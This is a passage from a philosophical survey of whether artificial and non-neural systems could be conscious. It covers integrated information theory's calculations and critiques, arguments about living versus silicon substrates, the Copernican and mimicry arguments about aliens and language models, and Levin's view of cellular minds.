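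The two systems differ when we cut a connection by replacing its signal with noise. In the copying pair, cutting the connection from A to B halves the chance that both units will be on next, a loss of 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 ibit. In the chain, B sends no signal to A, so cutting in that direction changes nothing.

| Direction cut | Pair: loss in ibits | Pair: loss per connection | Chain: loss in ibits | Chain: loss per connection |
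|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| B to A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | ½ | ¼ |

The chain's φₛ is therefore 0. Cutting the connection from A to B would make a difference, but the theory treats a system as no more unified than its weakest division. Each unit on its own also has a φₛ of 0, since A's next state depends on the coin and B's depends on A, so the theory implies that the chain contains no experience.

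For the copying pair, all three cuts lose 1 ibit per connection. The definitions break such a tie by choosing the cut with the largest total loss, so the pair's φₛ is 2 ibits. It would be 1 without the tie rule. These figures depend on the 2023 definitions. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a further requirement, that a system's present state must define a range of alternatives for itself, which could change the score.

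Under IIT's 2023 definitions, two relays that copy each other form a conscious subject unless they are part of something more integrated. Other theorists consider it a problem if a theory counts tiny networks as conscious, and they add conditions to exclude them. IIT's supporters accept that such networks are conscious and say that their experience would be minute.

### The exclusion rule and the total Φ

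Many overlapping sets of units in a brain would have a positive φₛ. According to IIT, the set with the highest φₛ is a subject, called a complex, and no other set that overlaps it is a subject. The investigator then removes the complex's units and searches the rest for the next complex. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, two of the units together have a φₛ of 0.17, all three have 0.13, and one of the pair by itself has 0.04. The pair is therefore the complex, and the third unit is not part of the subject although it is connected to the pair.

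The rule gives a definite count of subjects where information closure theory could not. Suppose two copying pairs sit side by side, unconnected. A cut between the pairs makes no difference, so the four units together score 0 and there are exactly two subjects. The rule also offers an answer to the boundary problem that panpsychists face. It resembles Putnam's stipulation that no subject can contain another, except that a calculation decides whether the part or the whole counts as the subject.

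The drawback is that whether something is a subject can depend on what is next to it. If an engineer wired the copying pair into a larger system with a higher φₛ, the pair would stop being a subject even if A and B behaved as before. Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this conflicts with the axiom of intrinsicality. Barrett and colleagues reply that an experience is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on any observer's point of view, even if surrounding matter can affect it. That removes the contradiction, but it is still odd that a new wire could end an experience without changing anything inside the system that had it.

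Exclusion also applies to the size of the units and the length of the time steps. Someone could describe a brain as molecules changing over microseconds or as groups of neurons changing over tenths of a second. The theory selects the description with the highest φₛ, provided each large unit is more integrated than anything inside it.

φₛ determines which sets of units are subjects. A different quantity, Φ, is meant to give the amount of experience. To find it, the investigator takes every group of units within the complex and works out what that group's state implies about earlier and later states of the complex. If the group has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect that agree with those of the whole, it contributes a distinction. In the copying pair, A has its cause and its effect in B, and B has its cause and effect in A, so each of them contributes one. Where distinctions concern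 the same units in the same states, relations bind them together. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations.

According to IIT, an experience is identical to a system's cause-effect structure, so the shape of that structure should explain what the experience is like. The best-developed example is the experience of space. When units are connected in a flat grid, neighbouring groups overlap like spots in a visual field, some containing others and some only touching. A one-way chain of units gives the overlaps a direction, which the theory's supporters connect with the feeling that time flows. Barrett and colleagues think no other major theory offers such an account.

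### Feedforward networks and grids

The chain's result also holds for larger feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output and never return. φₛ is 0 unless a system is strongly connected, meaning that you can get from any unit to any other by following the connections in their proper direction. A feedforward network can always be cut without severing any connections, so the network as a whole has no experience, however many units it has and however well it recognizes faces. A single unit inside it that preserved its own state might still count as a tiny subject of experience.

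Under IIT, the connections that matter are the physical ones in the chip that runs an AI program, not those in the feedforward network engineers often draw to represent it. The theory also implies that two systems can have the same abilities but differ in whether they are conscious. Given enough units, a feedforward network can match what a network with loops does over a limited time, and critics base the "unfolding argument" against IIT's testability on this fact.

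Integrated information theory also implies that some systems can have a great deal of experience while doing almost nothing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to this implication in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* in 2014. His example was expander graphs, networks so thoroughly connected that every way of dividing them severs many connections. Such a network can be built from simple logic gates that only check a message for errors, and if it is large enough, it has more integrated information than a human brain. Aaronson thought it absurd to call this network more conscious than a person, and concluded that integrated information is not sufficient for consciousness.

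Tononi accepted this conclusion and said in his reply the same year that even a flat grid of simple gates would be conscious if it was big enough. He compared its experience to that of someone staring at a blank wall, which seems empty but contains many places, each in its own relation to the others. He also pointed out that parts of the human cortex are wired like grids. He thought intuition was a poor guide to such cases, since we would never have guessed that the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, contributes little or nothing to experience.

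A flat grid is easier to divide than an expander. A square grid of 10,000 gates has 19,800 links between neighbours, and a straight cut across the middle severs only 100 of them. But Φ adds up the contributions of groups within the grid, and every connected group contributes. A two-by-two grid has 13 such groups, and a three-by-three grid has 218. Aaronson was using an older definition of Φ, but the problem remains under the current one. Barrett and colleagues say that the Φ of a grid with every gate switched off has no upper limit as gates are added.

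They offer a less troubling interpretation of this result. The inactive grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, with no objects and no sense of time. If we describe consciousness along several dimensions, including complexity and variety, the grid is high only in average Φ and has minimal consciousness overall. This makes the result easier to accept, but it changes the theory, since Albantakis and colleagues identify Φ with the quantity of consciousness. The interpretation also doesn't cover active grids. An engineer could make the gates switch on and off in elaborate patterns, and then the experience would presumably be varied as well as large.

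The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. Aaronson thinks a theory must respect our confidence that a grid isn't conscious. Tononi tests the theory on people, who we know have experiences, and would trust it elsewhere if it passes. Kanai and Fujisawa defend the same kind of inference, which is reasonable in principle, but the human evidence doesn't test the part of IIT that implies grids can be conscious. Barrett and colleagues judge that the experiments so far fit equally well with weaker theories, in which human consciousness goes with brain activity that is both unified and varied. Someone could accept all those results and still reject the claim that every system with a high Φ has a rich experience.

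### A computer that simulates a conscious system

IIT also has an unpopular implication for ordinary computers. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compared small networks of logic gates with a basic computer programmed to simulate them. The computer matched each network's behaviour completely. The paper concluded that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever function they carry out.

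*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one of these comparisons, between a system of four gates and a 117-gate computer that simulates it. The four gates form a single complex with a positive φₛ and a structure of many distinctions and relations. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of 0. Some of its parts, including the clock and the memory registers, do have a positive φₛ, so on this account the computer is a collection of tiny subjects rather than a single one. But the structures of these parts are trivial, and they would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

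Under IIT, we cannot recover the original system by grouping the computer's gates into large units. The computer must store the simulated state of P somewhere, so we could treat the relevant gates as one unit, do the same for Q, R and S, and get four units with the original transition matrix. IIT permits large units, but only if each is integrated. Without this condition, according to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, an investigator could "make something out of nothing". These four units fail the condition because this kind of computer uses the same circuitry to update P, Q, R and S in turn, so it has no separate, integrated part for each.

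The argument depends heavily on this condition, and a functionalist can reject it because she thinks the four simulated gates affect one another in every way that matters, even though the effects pass through shared hardware. Kanai and Ma's conclusion about simulated brains assumed that the simulation reproduces the brain's intrinsic organization. Supporters of IIT deny that a conventional computer does this. They and the functionalist could agree on every fact about the circuit and still disagree about which of its causal relations matter for consciousness.

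Tononi and Christof Koch give a popular version of the argument in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014). They say that a computer simulating a brain won't be conscious, just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself. This comparison assumes that experience is like gravity. If experience is more like arithmetic, the simulation will have it, because a simulated calculation is a real calculation. Their argument from circuitry is better. A digital gate connects directly to only a few others, whereas a neuron connects to thousands, so Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer would break up into many small complexes that have little integrated information and change at the speed of the computer's clock.

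Tononi and Koch accept that an electronic device with the brain's pattern of physical connections could be conscious. Marshall and colleagues likewise say only that computers are not conscious in virtue of the functions they perform. They say it remains to be studied whether any could be conscious in virtue of their physical causal structure. The figures for the 117-gate computer support the claim about functions, but they do not come from a survey of real processors.

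Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes this side of the theory with variations on a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with artificial parts that do the same job. The person behaves normally and keeps saying that she is conscious. If IIT is correct, her experience could shrink or vanish, depending on how the new parts are wired, and nothing she said or did would show it. Shanahan also finds a tension in how the theory treats self-knowledge, because if the person would say the same things with or without the experience, it is hard to see how the experience explains what she says. Shanahan still thinks that both IIT and functionalism have something to offer.

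### Whether IIT is panpsychist or functionalist

IIT's critics often accuse it of panpsychism, a charge Tononi and Koch deny in a subtitle. They accept that very simple systems may have a little experience, but not that mere aggregates, such as a heap of sand, have any. Barrett and colleagues nonetheless describe the theory as a distinct form of panpsychism. On their account, complexes fill all of space and time, and every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex at any moment. Almost all of these complexes are tiny subjects of experience, which Tononi and his colleagues call "ontological dust". A large subject forms only where matter is arranged in a very complex way, and its borders shift as the matter interacts.

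These positions are closer than they sound. Tononi and Koch ask which objects are conscious, while Barrett and colleagues ask whether any matter belongs to no conscious subject. A heap of sand could lack consciousness as a whole even if all its matter belonged to tiny conscious subjects. Most panpsychists say the same about rocks.

The claim that there are no gaps is less secure. Every part of the one-way chain had a φₛ of 0, so a world made of such chains would contain no experience. Whether the real world has gaps therefore depends on physics as well as the definitions. If every piece of matter affects its own future to some degree, the tiling might be complete.

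IIT differs from the main forms of panpsychism in its reasoning. Panpsychists attribute experience to matter in order to explain human experience, while supporters of IIT first worked out a rule for human experience and then used it to infer where else experience occurs. The exclusion rule also contradicts constitutive panpsychism, because under IIT the neurons in a person's complex have no experiences of their own while they belong to it. *Only what exists can cause* makes the stronger claim that only the person exists in an absolute sense, while her neurons exist only relative to an observer. The panpsychist view closest to IIT is that small subjects cease to exist when they fuse into a large one.

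That claim about neurons makes IIT sound like idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. But Albantakis and colleagues also assume that a world exists and persists independently of anyone's experience of it, and *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0’s Realist Idealism* examines the tension between these two commitments. An investigator doesn't need to resolve it, because the procedure for finding complexes is the same whatever she thinks neurons ultimately are.

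The philosopher Ignacio Cea has argued that IIT is a form of functionalist emergentism. Both terms partly fit. Like functionalism, the theory defines experience through causes and effects, regardless of material. It also attributes experience to wholes whose parts lack it. However, most functionalists think that if one system reproduces all the transitions between another's states, the two share the same mental states, and the 117-gate computer is supposed to be a counterexample. IIT is functionalist only if we define functional roles by the direct effects of physical units on one another. Computational functionalists define these roles more abstractly, which makes IIT a rival to their view.

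IIT shares with panpsychism the view that experience can occur in very simple things, and with functionalism the view that it doesn't require neurons. It differs from both on whether a computer that perfectly imitates a person is conscious. IIT also has a rule for determining what counts as a subject, which panpsychism lacks, and a fixed level of detail, which functionalism lacks. For identifying minds, these features matter more than whether the theory is called panpsychist or functionalist.

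### What nobody can calculate

That rule is of limited use if nobody can apply it. A system of n on-off units has 2ⁿ states, so the 117-gate computer has about 10³⁵, far too many to list. The number of candidate sets of units grows at the same rate. Just ten units can be divided into two or more parts in 115,974 ways, before counting the direction of each cut. Those ten units also form 1,023 groups that might contribute distinctions, and relations can hold among any number of distinctions.

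Showing that φₛ is 0 is sometimes easy, because a single cut that makes no difference is enough. Supporters of IIT can therefore give a verdict on a feedforward network of any size. Establishing a positive value is much harder, because the investigator has to check that no other cut matters less and that no overlapping set has a higher φₛ.

Faster computers would not solve the whole problem. Barrett and colleagues argue that the theory's quantities are not well defined for real physical systems, including brains. The formulas need the probability of the next state given only the present one. Many descriptions of a system don't supply this, because the next state also depends on the past. Suppose a lamp cycles through three internal states and is lit in only one of them. If we describe it only as lit or dark, "dark" doesn't determine the probability that it will be lit next, because the lamp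 stays dark after one dark step and lights up after two.

We could describe the lamp by its three internal states instead. But the exclusion rule requires comparing all possible descriptions, so if even one has no defined score, the theory can fail to give a result for the whole system. One possible fix is to treat every possible past as equally likely. Barrett and Pedro Mediano found in 2019 that, for some systems, the result of doing this never converges as one considers longer pasts.

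Continuous quantities raise a similar difficulty. The theory gives equal weight to all possible states, which is impossible for a quantity such as voltage unless it has strict upper and lower limits. The most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields, so Barrett and colleagues think IIT needs a new mathematical form to fit them. They are undecided about whether anyone will find one.

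Kanai and Fujisawa's judgement that IIT is already universal therefore needs qualifying. The theory gives definite results for the idealized systems its formulas describe, in which discrete units change in discrete steps and the next state depends only on the present one. It doesn't yet give results for arbitrary physical systems, and nobody has calculated Φ for a real one.

Brain researchers use other measures in place of Φ. The best known is the perturbational complexity index, for which an investigator stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse and measures how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. Some scientists call such measures approximations to Φ, but Barrett and colleagues argue that they are only proxies. Newton's theory counts as an approximation to Einstein's because physicists can calculate how far apart their predictions for a rocket could be. Nobody can calculate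 how far the index could be from a brain's Φ, because that Φ has no defined value. When researchers tested several proposed proxies on the same simple models, the measures often moved in opposite directions.

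## Whether experience requires living or neural material

An investigator who can't calculate Φ for a real system might use the system's material as a simpler guide. Everything we confidently call conscious is alive and has neurons. Experience may need such material, or evolution on Earth may have just happened to build every complex animal this way. Assuming that experience needs neurons would be neurocentric, but several philosophers and scientists have argued that it needs something biological.

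### Degrees of substrate flexibility

A property is substrate flexible if different kinds of material can realize it. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel point out that this is a matter of degree. Only a very narrow range of physical things can be an ordinary hydrogen atom, while a cup can be made of glass or ceramic, but not air. Hardly anything is completely tied to one material or free of all such limits, so it is more useful to ask how substrate flexible experience is than whether it is "substrate independent".

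Whether experience requires living or neural material depends on how specifically we describe the experience. Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, gives the example of an eagle's flight. Perhaps only an animal with an eagle's body can fly exactly as an eagle does, but bats and insects also fly. Similarly, the exact pain a person feels when she stubs her toe may require a nervous system very like hers, even if creatures with very different internal structures can feel something.

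### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that silicon could support experience comes from Tom Cuda in 1985 and David Chalmers in the 1990s. It is the thought experiment that Shanahan adapted to criticize IIT, and it runs as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have.
2. The chip sends its neighbours the same signals as before, so the rest of the brain carries on unchanged and so does the person's behaviour.
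3. The surgeons repeat the operation until only chips remain. The person still says that she is conscious and that she never noticed a difference.
4. We normally trust what people say about their own experience, so we should trust her.
5. A system with silicon parts in place of neurons can therefore be conscious.

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons, over a series of operations, with silicon chips that function in the same way. If silicon could not support experience, her experience would have to fade or stop at some point during the operations, while she went on describing vivid colours. Chalmers thought this very implausible.

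However, we can't tell from her reports whether her experience survives, because the chips guarantee that she will say the same things either way. Block objects that the argument begs the question, because if experience depends on material, hers does change as the chips go in. She might not notice, since experience can change without the change itself being experienced. Pober and Schwitzgebel also doubt the reports she makes partway through the replacement.

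Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Block reject an earlier step in the argument, denying that the laws of nature allow a chip that does everything a neuron does. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao argues that much more goes on in a brain than all-or-nothing electrical signalling. A signal's travel time depends on the length of the fibres it travels along, and small timing differences can have large effects later. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, pores that control its electrical state and respond to different chemicals in different ways. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and acts on structures inside the cell, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Blood flow and the glial cells that surround and support neurons also matter.

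Neurons also change slowly on the inside. These changes may produce no immediate signal but alter how the cell responds a week later, so Cao counts them as part of what the cell does. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adds evidence that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. A replacement part that did all of this would probably have to be another neuron.

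If these critics are right, nobody could carry out even the first operation as described, and the argument fails. But they have not shown that silicon can't support experience or that functionalism is false. Cao says her argument concerns only whether other materials could have the brain's functional organization, and that it is compatible with Chalmers's view that systems with the same organization have the same experience. She calls herself a "chauvinistic functionalist". Her argument casts doubt on Putnam's conjecture that very different physical systems have mental states like ours.

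The objection is also stronger against exact copies than against good approximations. Coffee changes the chemistry of a person's neurons without ending her experience. If a chip changed her behaviour no more than coffee does, the original argument would keep much of its strength. Godfrey-Smith argues that once behaviour changes, we need not suppose that experience continues, but a very small change gives little reason to think it has stopped. Nobody knows whether silicon parts could replace neurons across a whole brain, even approximately.

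Some of this could become measurable. Seth describes methods for testing whether a system's large-scale activity predicts its own future just as well as the fine details do. Engineers design computers to work this way, so programmers can ignore the transistors. If large-scale brain activity turned out to be equally self-contained, surgeons might be able to change the details without disturbing it. Seth suspects that brains did not evolve such a clean separation between large-scale activity and fine details.

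### The case for living material

Showing that neurons are hard to replace doesn't show that experience needs biology. Seth argues for this stronger claim by defending biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be based on carbon, and he doesn't claim to have proved that a conscious artefact is impossible.

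Seth's case starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't match. Seth thinks that we experience the brain's best guess. Some guesses concern the inside of the body, and their main purpose is to keep conditions such as blood pressure within safe limits. On his view, vision presents objects in space because we use it to find out what is there, whereas emotions feel good or bad because they help to keep us alive.

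Staying alive involves every cell in the body, not just the brain. Each cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Neither a car factory nor a computer produces itself. In a living thing, the processes that guide behaviour and the material that carries them out continually remake each other. Seth suggests that the most basic experience may be a shapeless feeling of being alive, on which all other experiences build.

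Godfrey-Smith has suggested that experience may depend on metabolism, the chemistry by which cells obtain energy and maintain themselves. Thagard points out in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that all real information processing uses energy, and that how much a system needs depends on its material. This is a good reason to doubt that every material could support thought in practice, but it doesn't show that a machine with enough power would lack experience.

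Seth's account may well explain why human experience has the character it does, but that wouldn't show that all experience requires living material. Feathers help explain how eagles fly, but aircraft fly without them. Pober and Schwitzgebel say that neither Seth nor Godfrey-Smith gives clear grounds for treating self-production or metabolism as strictly necessary. That every known conscious being is alive is only weak evidence that life is necessary, because they all also have neurons and descend from a common ancestor, and we know of no conscious being that has only some of these features.

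In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block makes a more cautious case. He distinguishes a causal role from its realizer, the mechanism that fills it. Fragility, for instance, is a tendency to break when struck, and its realizer in a wine glass is something about the glass's structure. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block thinks many theorists have neglected the possibility that experience requires the biological realizers beneath the brain's computations. He accepts that someone could describe those realizers as computing too, but thinks that if we keep looking at smaller mechanisms, we eventually reach something that doesn't compute.

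Block's possibility would remain open even if a computer carried out all the brain's computations. But investigators have little to look for until someone specifies which realizers matter. An octopus may lack experience if only human realizers matter, while a great many organisms could have it if any electrochemical signalling is enough. Shevlin's specificity problem arises for mechanisms below the level of computation as well as for modules and broadcasts.

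It also matters whether the requirement is life or neurons. Both requirements exclude computers, but if only life is needed, a slime mould or an alien with no nerve cells remains a candidate. A requirement for neurons also needs a definition of "neuron", because in molluscs the fibres that carry signals into a cell and those that carry them out are often much less distinct than ours, and a single fibre may do both. Evidence that human neurons can't be replaced by silicon doesn't support a general requirement for neurons, since it concerns how to duplicate one kind of brain. Seth's argument from self-production doesn't support one either, since it applies to every living cell.

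### The argument from alien species

Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that only something very like a human brain may have human-like experience. They argue that experience of some kind is nevertheless possible in substantially different materials. Assuming that conscious beings consist entirely of matter, they reason as follows:

1. The universe contains, at some time in its history, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
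2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

A species is behaviourally sophisticated if its members can pursue complex goals, communicate in complex ways and cooperate. This definition doesn't assume that they feel anything. The figure of a thousand is based on estimates of how often technological civilizations arise. In one survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one civilization per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand civilizations in total would be only one per billion galaxies. However, these estimates are opinions about something that nobody has observed, and some astrobiologists think Earth may have the only technological civilization.

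The argument for varied substrates relies on chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but there are about 10⁵⁴ possible sets using the same few elements. Our set is close to optimal in the range of sizes it offers and in how its members interact with water, but researchers found thousands of others that did as well, in a search they did not consider exhaustive. Life elsewhere might also use different elements. Silicon forms many more stable compounds in clouds of sulphuric acid, like those on Venus, than it does in water, so organisms there might attach silicon to a carbon framework. The framework itself probably couldn't be silicon, because silicon chains form only in extreme cold and their building blocks form only at high temperatures.

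A sophisticated organism would also need a large body with specialized parts, including cells or something similar that carry adaptable signals. Life without membranes might never develop such a body. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could meet these requirements.

The argument that some other behaviourally sophisticated species are conscious extends the Copernican principle in cosmology, the principle that we should not assume we occupy a privileged place in the universe. The Copernican principle of consciousness is the default assumption, which evidence could overturn, that we are not specially privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings with respect to consciousness. If only 2 per cent of such species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. We would need much less luck if 20 per cent were.

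The argument depends most on this step, which has two problems. The first is that only conscious beings can discover that they are conscious. If humanity is like a random draw from all sophisticated species, our being conscious is ten times as probable if 20 per cent of those species are conscious as it is if only 2 per cent are, so it is evidence for the higher figure. But if we should think of ourselves as a random draw from the conscious species, we were certain to be conscious on either figure, and our consciousness is evidence for neither.

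Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, answer this worry by saying that we can define an observer by its behaviour, so that sophisticated aliens without experience also count as observers and belong in the draw. This rescues the argument, but it gives people who think the draw should include only conscious beings little reason to change their minds. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that similar disputes affect other arguments from our own position in the world.

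The other problem is that the Copernican principle by itself doesn't settle which materials can support experience. If only two hundred of the thousand species were conscious, and those were the only ones that shared our biochemistry, the proportion would still be 20 per cent, but no substantially different substrate would support experience. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that we should expect sophisticated species without experience to lack some important ability as well, and that there is no reason to expect such a deficit in every chemistry except ours. They add that we shouldn't assume our substrate is special any more than we assume our location is.

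The first part of this reply assumes that experience goes along with something functionally important. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that even Block, who rejects functionalism, expects this of beings that evolved naturally. They also say that a strange enough interior, such as undifferentiated wood, could cancel the presumption that an alien is conscious. Someone who thinks experience requires our biology can ask why an unfamiliar chemistry couldn't do the same. It could, if there were reason to think the difference mattered. The argument shifts the burden of proof onto those who think our biochemistry is special. It is very persuasive when the difference is one amino acid, and less so as the chemistry becomes stranger.

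Pober and Schwitzgebel's argument opposes only the view that experience requires the particular molecules found in life on Earth. They count substrates as substantially different if they consist of different basic molecules, so a carbon-based animal with unfamiliar amino acids would have a substantially different substrate from ours. Every species in the argument evolved and is alive, and each probably has specialized signalling cells. Someone who thinks that experience requires life, or even something like a nervous system, can therefore accept every step. Seth could do so without giving up biological naturalism, because self-production can presumably occur in many chemistries.

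### Silicon chips and machines that imitate people

Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether silicon chips could support experience. Pober thinks we should assume that today's chips can't until we have a reason to believe otherwise, because he regards the ability to support experience as a special property that we should presume a material lacks. He doesn't hold that experience requires life. Schwitzgebel is more open to the possibility. Once we accept that our own substrate isn't necessary, he sees no good reason to exclude silicon, provided that it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. Someone who wanted to exclude it would need to argue that it can't support such behaviour, or that it is inferior to carbon for some other reason.

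Schwitzgebel and Pober agree on all the evidence but differ about what to believe when there is none. Pober's default is natural for a lump of granite, which does nothing to suggest experience. It is harder to justify for a material that supports sophisticated behaviour, since both rely on such behaviour as evidence of experience in aliens. They also agree that behaviour is better evidence in some cases than in others. In their joint argument about mimicry, they claim that an alien who steps out of a spaceship and greets us gives us better evidence of experience than a robot designed to greet us in the same way.

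The model for this argument is animal mimicry. In the textbook case, a monarch butterfly's colours are a sign that it is toxic, and the viceroy butterfly evolved similar colours because predators avoid monarchs. The viceroy might be toxic too, but its colours alone don't give us much reason to think so, because the predators' reaction already explains them. A toy that says "hello" is similar. In people, the word normally indicates an intention to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers copied it from people so that children would recognize it.

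Schwitzgebel and Pober think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mimics of this kind. In the main stage of training, developers adjust a model so that its output matches patterns in human writing. If people had written different things about the same world, the model's output would have been different. Its talk of feelings can therefore be explained well without assuming that it has any. They accept that a model becomes less of a pure mimic when later training rewards it for being correct or achieving practical goals. The argument would not apply to a system that learned mainly by acting in the world.

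This argument only removes one reason to believe that a machine is conscious; it doesn't show that the machine isn't. Nor does it depend on what the machine is made of. The same doubt would apply to a living creature from another planet that had evolved to imitate conscious beings, but not to a silicon probe that aliens had built to explore and repair itself. Because the argument concerns outward signs, an investigator can still look inside a machine for a global workspace or anything else that a theory requires.

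*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) takes the opposite view, that if a machine matched a person on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to attribute experience to only one of them on the basis of that performance. This is right if performance is all the evidence we have. But we usually also know where a machine came from, and that can affect how strong its performance is as evidence, just as a signature identical to a genuine one is weaker evidence once we learn that a forger wrote it.

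Imitating an ability well enough might require having it. Schwitzgebel and Pober observe that the obvious way to behave for a long time as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. Successful mimicry can therefore be evidence of memory or planning. Whether it is also evidence of experience depends on whether systems with those abilities also have experience, which functionalists and their opponents dispute.

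### What each approach implies about material

Panpsychists can't deny that silicon contains experience or something like it, but they can still say that only certain materials make up a larger subject. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a related view they call Biological Idealism, on which experience is fundamental to nature but only living, self-producing bodies are subjects. They distinguish it from panpsychism because it treats matter as an appearance within a deeper, experiential reality. On their view, a subject must be alive but doesn't need neurons, and no computer is a subject.

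They exclude computers partly by definition. They use "consciousness" for the ongoing process of being a living subject, which they think continues even in dreamless sleep. If a machine had feelings without that process, they say, we would need a different word for those feelings. This leaves open whether there could be something it is like to be the machine. A theory that treats experience as a basic feature of reality can still favour familiar materials, just as a theory that starts from physics can.

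Functionalists hold that a material can support a mental state if it can fill the right causal role, but they need not believe that silicon can fill that role. Someone who defines the role in as much detail as Cao does may conclude that only neurons can support human mental states, while someone who defines it loosely will admit many materials. Block's dilemma about liberalism and chauvinism therefore also applies to chemistry. Computational functionalists have less scope to exclude silicon, because a program can run on any suitable computer. If the right computation is enough for experience, and a digital computer can carry it out, it doesn't matter that the computer is made of silicon.

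Seth groups IIT with theories that describe the brain's dynamics, and says such theories are generally non-committal about whether the same dynamics in another material would be enough for experience. IIT's published definitions are less neutral because they ignore what a system is made of. They imply that a silicon device whose physical units followed exactly the same transition probabilities as a brain's would have exactly the same experience. Cao's objection gives IIT's defenders a reason to doubt that anyone could build such a device, but not to conclude that a different silicon device would lack experience, because the theory assigns each integrated structure its own experience, whether or not anything alive could have it. The theory excludes ordinary computers because of how their circuits are connected, and it would exclude neurons connected in the same way.

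## Applying the three approaches to cells, plants, organoids and groups

Even theorists who think that what a system is made of doesn't matter often describe consciousness in words that fit only brains. Others restrict it to brains from the start. *Qualia and Phenomenal Consciousness Arise From the Information Structure*, for example, assumes that consciousness requires nervous tissue, partly because consciousness disappears when the brain dies and is severely reduced when the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, is badly injured. These facts show that people need their brains to be conscious, but not what a creature without a thalamus would need.

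### Theories without the brain vocabulary

In *Brains and Where Else?*, a 2025 preprint, Rouleau and Levin look for features of current theories of consciousness that single out brains. According to a reader's comment on SelfAwarePatterns' *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, they took twenty or so theories, replaced the terms tied to neurons with general ones, and checked which theories still made sense. In *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, Levin describes a similar exercise he used to set his students. They took the abstract of a neuroscience paper and changed "neuron" to "cell" and "millisecond" to "minutes" or "hours". A few more changes of this kind turned it into an abstract for a developmental biology paper.

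Recurrent processing theory is easy to extend to cells. According to the theory, experience begins when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. If this is broadened from visual areas to the stages of any process, chemical processes in all kinds of cells meet the condition.

Rouleau and Levin conclude that most theories describe very similar operations and that references to particular neural structures hide the similarity. They attribute the focus on brains more to "convention and limitations of imagination" than to anything in the theories.

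Levin's talk gives examples of brain-like mechanisms elsewhere in the body. Every cell has ion channels, which control its voltage, and most cells have electrical junctions with their neighbours. Neurons inherited both from ancestors that had no nervous system. Levin's laboratory uses dyes to film the changing voltages across a frog embryo, much as a neuroscientist might scan a brain. He also describes how a tail grafted onto an axolotl's side slowly turns into a limb. The cells at the tail's tip become fingers, even though their immediate surroundings are those of a normal tail. Levin takes this as evidence that the cells are collectively pursuing a goal.

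Rouleau and Levin also make the stronger claim, in a passage that SelfAwarePatterns quotes, that "a kind of panpsychism" should be the baseline assumption. They argue that because brains evolved gradually from simpler living things, and each person develops gradually from a single cell, anyone who believes that experience begins at a sharp boundary ought to explain why. SelfAwarePatterns calls this naturalistic panpsychism. On this view, science can explain experience in physical and functional terms, but experience is much more common than people suppose. The panpsychists discussed earlier instead treat experience as basic.

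Gradual causes can have abrupt effects, as when water warms slowly and then boils, and this weakens the argument from continuity. Global workspace theorists think that broadcasting in the human brain has a similar threshold. General anaesthesia also seems to remove a person's experience completely while nearly all her cells stay alive. Levin could answer that her organs might still have experiences of their own, but that is the claim he needs to establish.

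### Levin's framework for minds in any material

Levin's general approach, set out in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), is to ask how much mind a system has and of what kind, rather than whether it has one. He sees no principled way to restrict consciousness to sophisticated brains, so he thinks we should take seriously the possibility of some degree of it in organs, tissues and artificial constructs with the same features as networks of neurons.

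He leaves open whether anything has none at all. He suggests that a minimal agent would need to be somewhat unpredictable and able to pursue a goal. He finds both properties in single particles, because quantum events are partly random and physicists can describe a particle's path as the one that satisfies a condition on a quantity called action. But physicists can derive the same path from the forces on the particle at each moment, without mentioning a goal. If pursuing a goal only means that the motion can be described this way, it is poor evidence of a mind.

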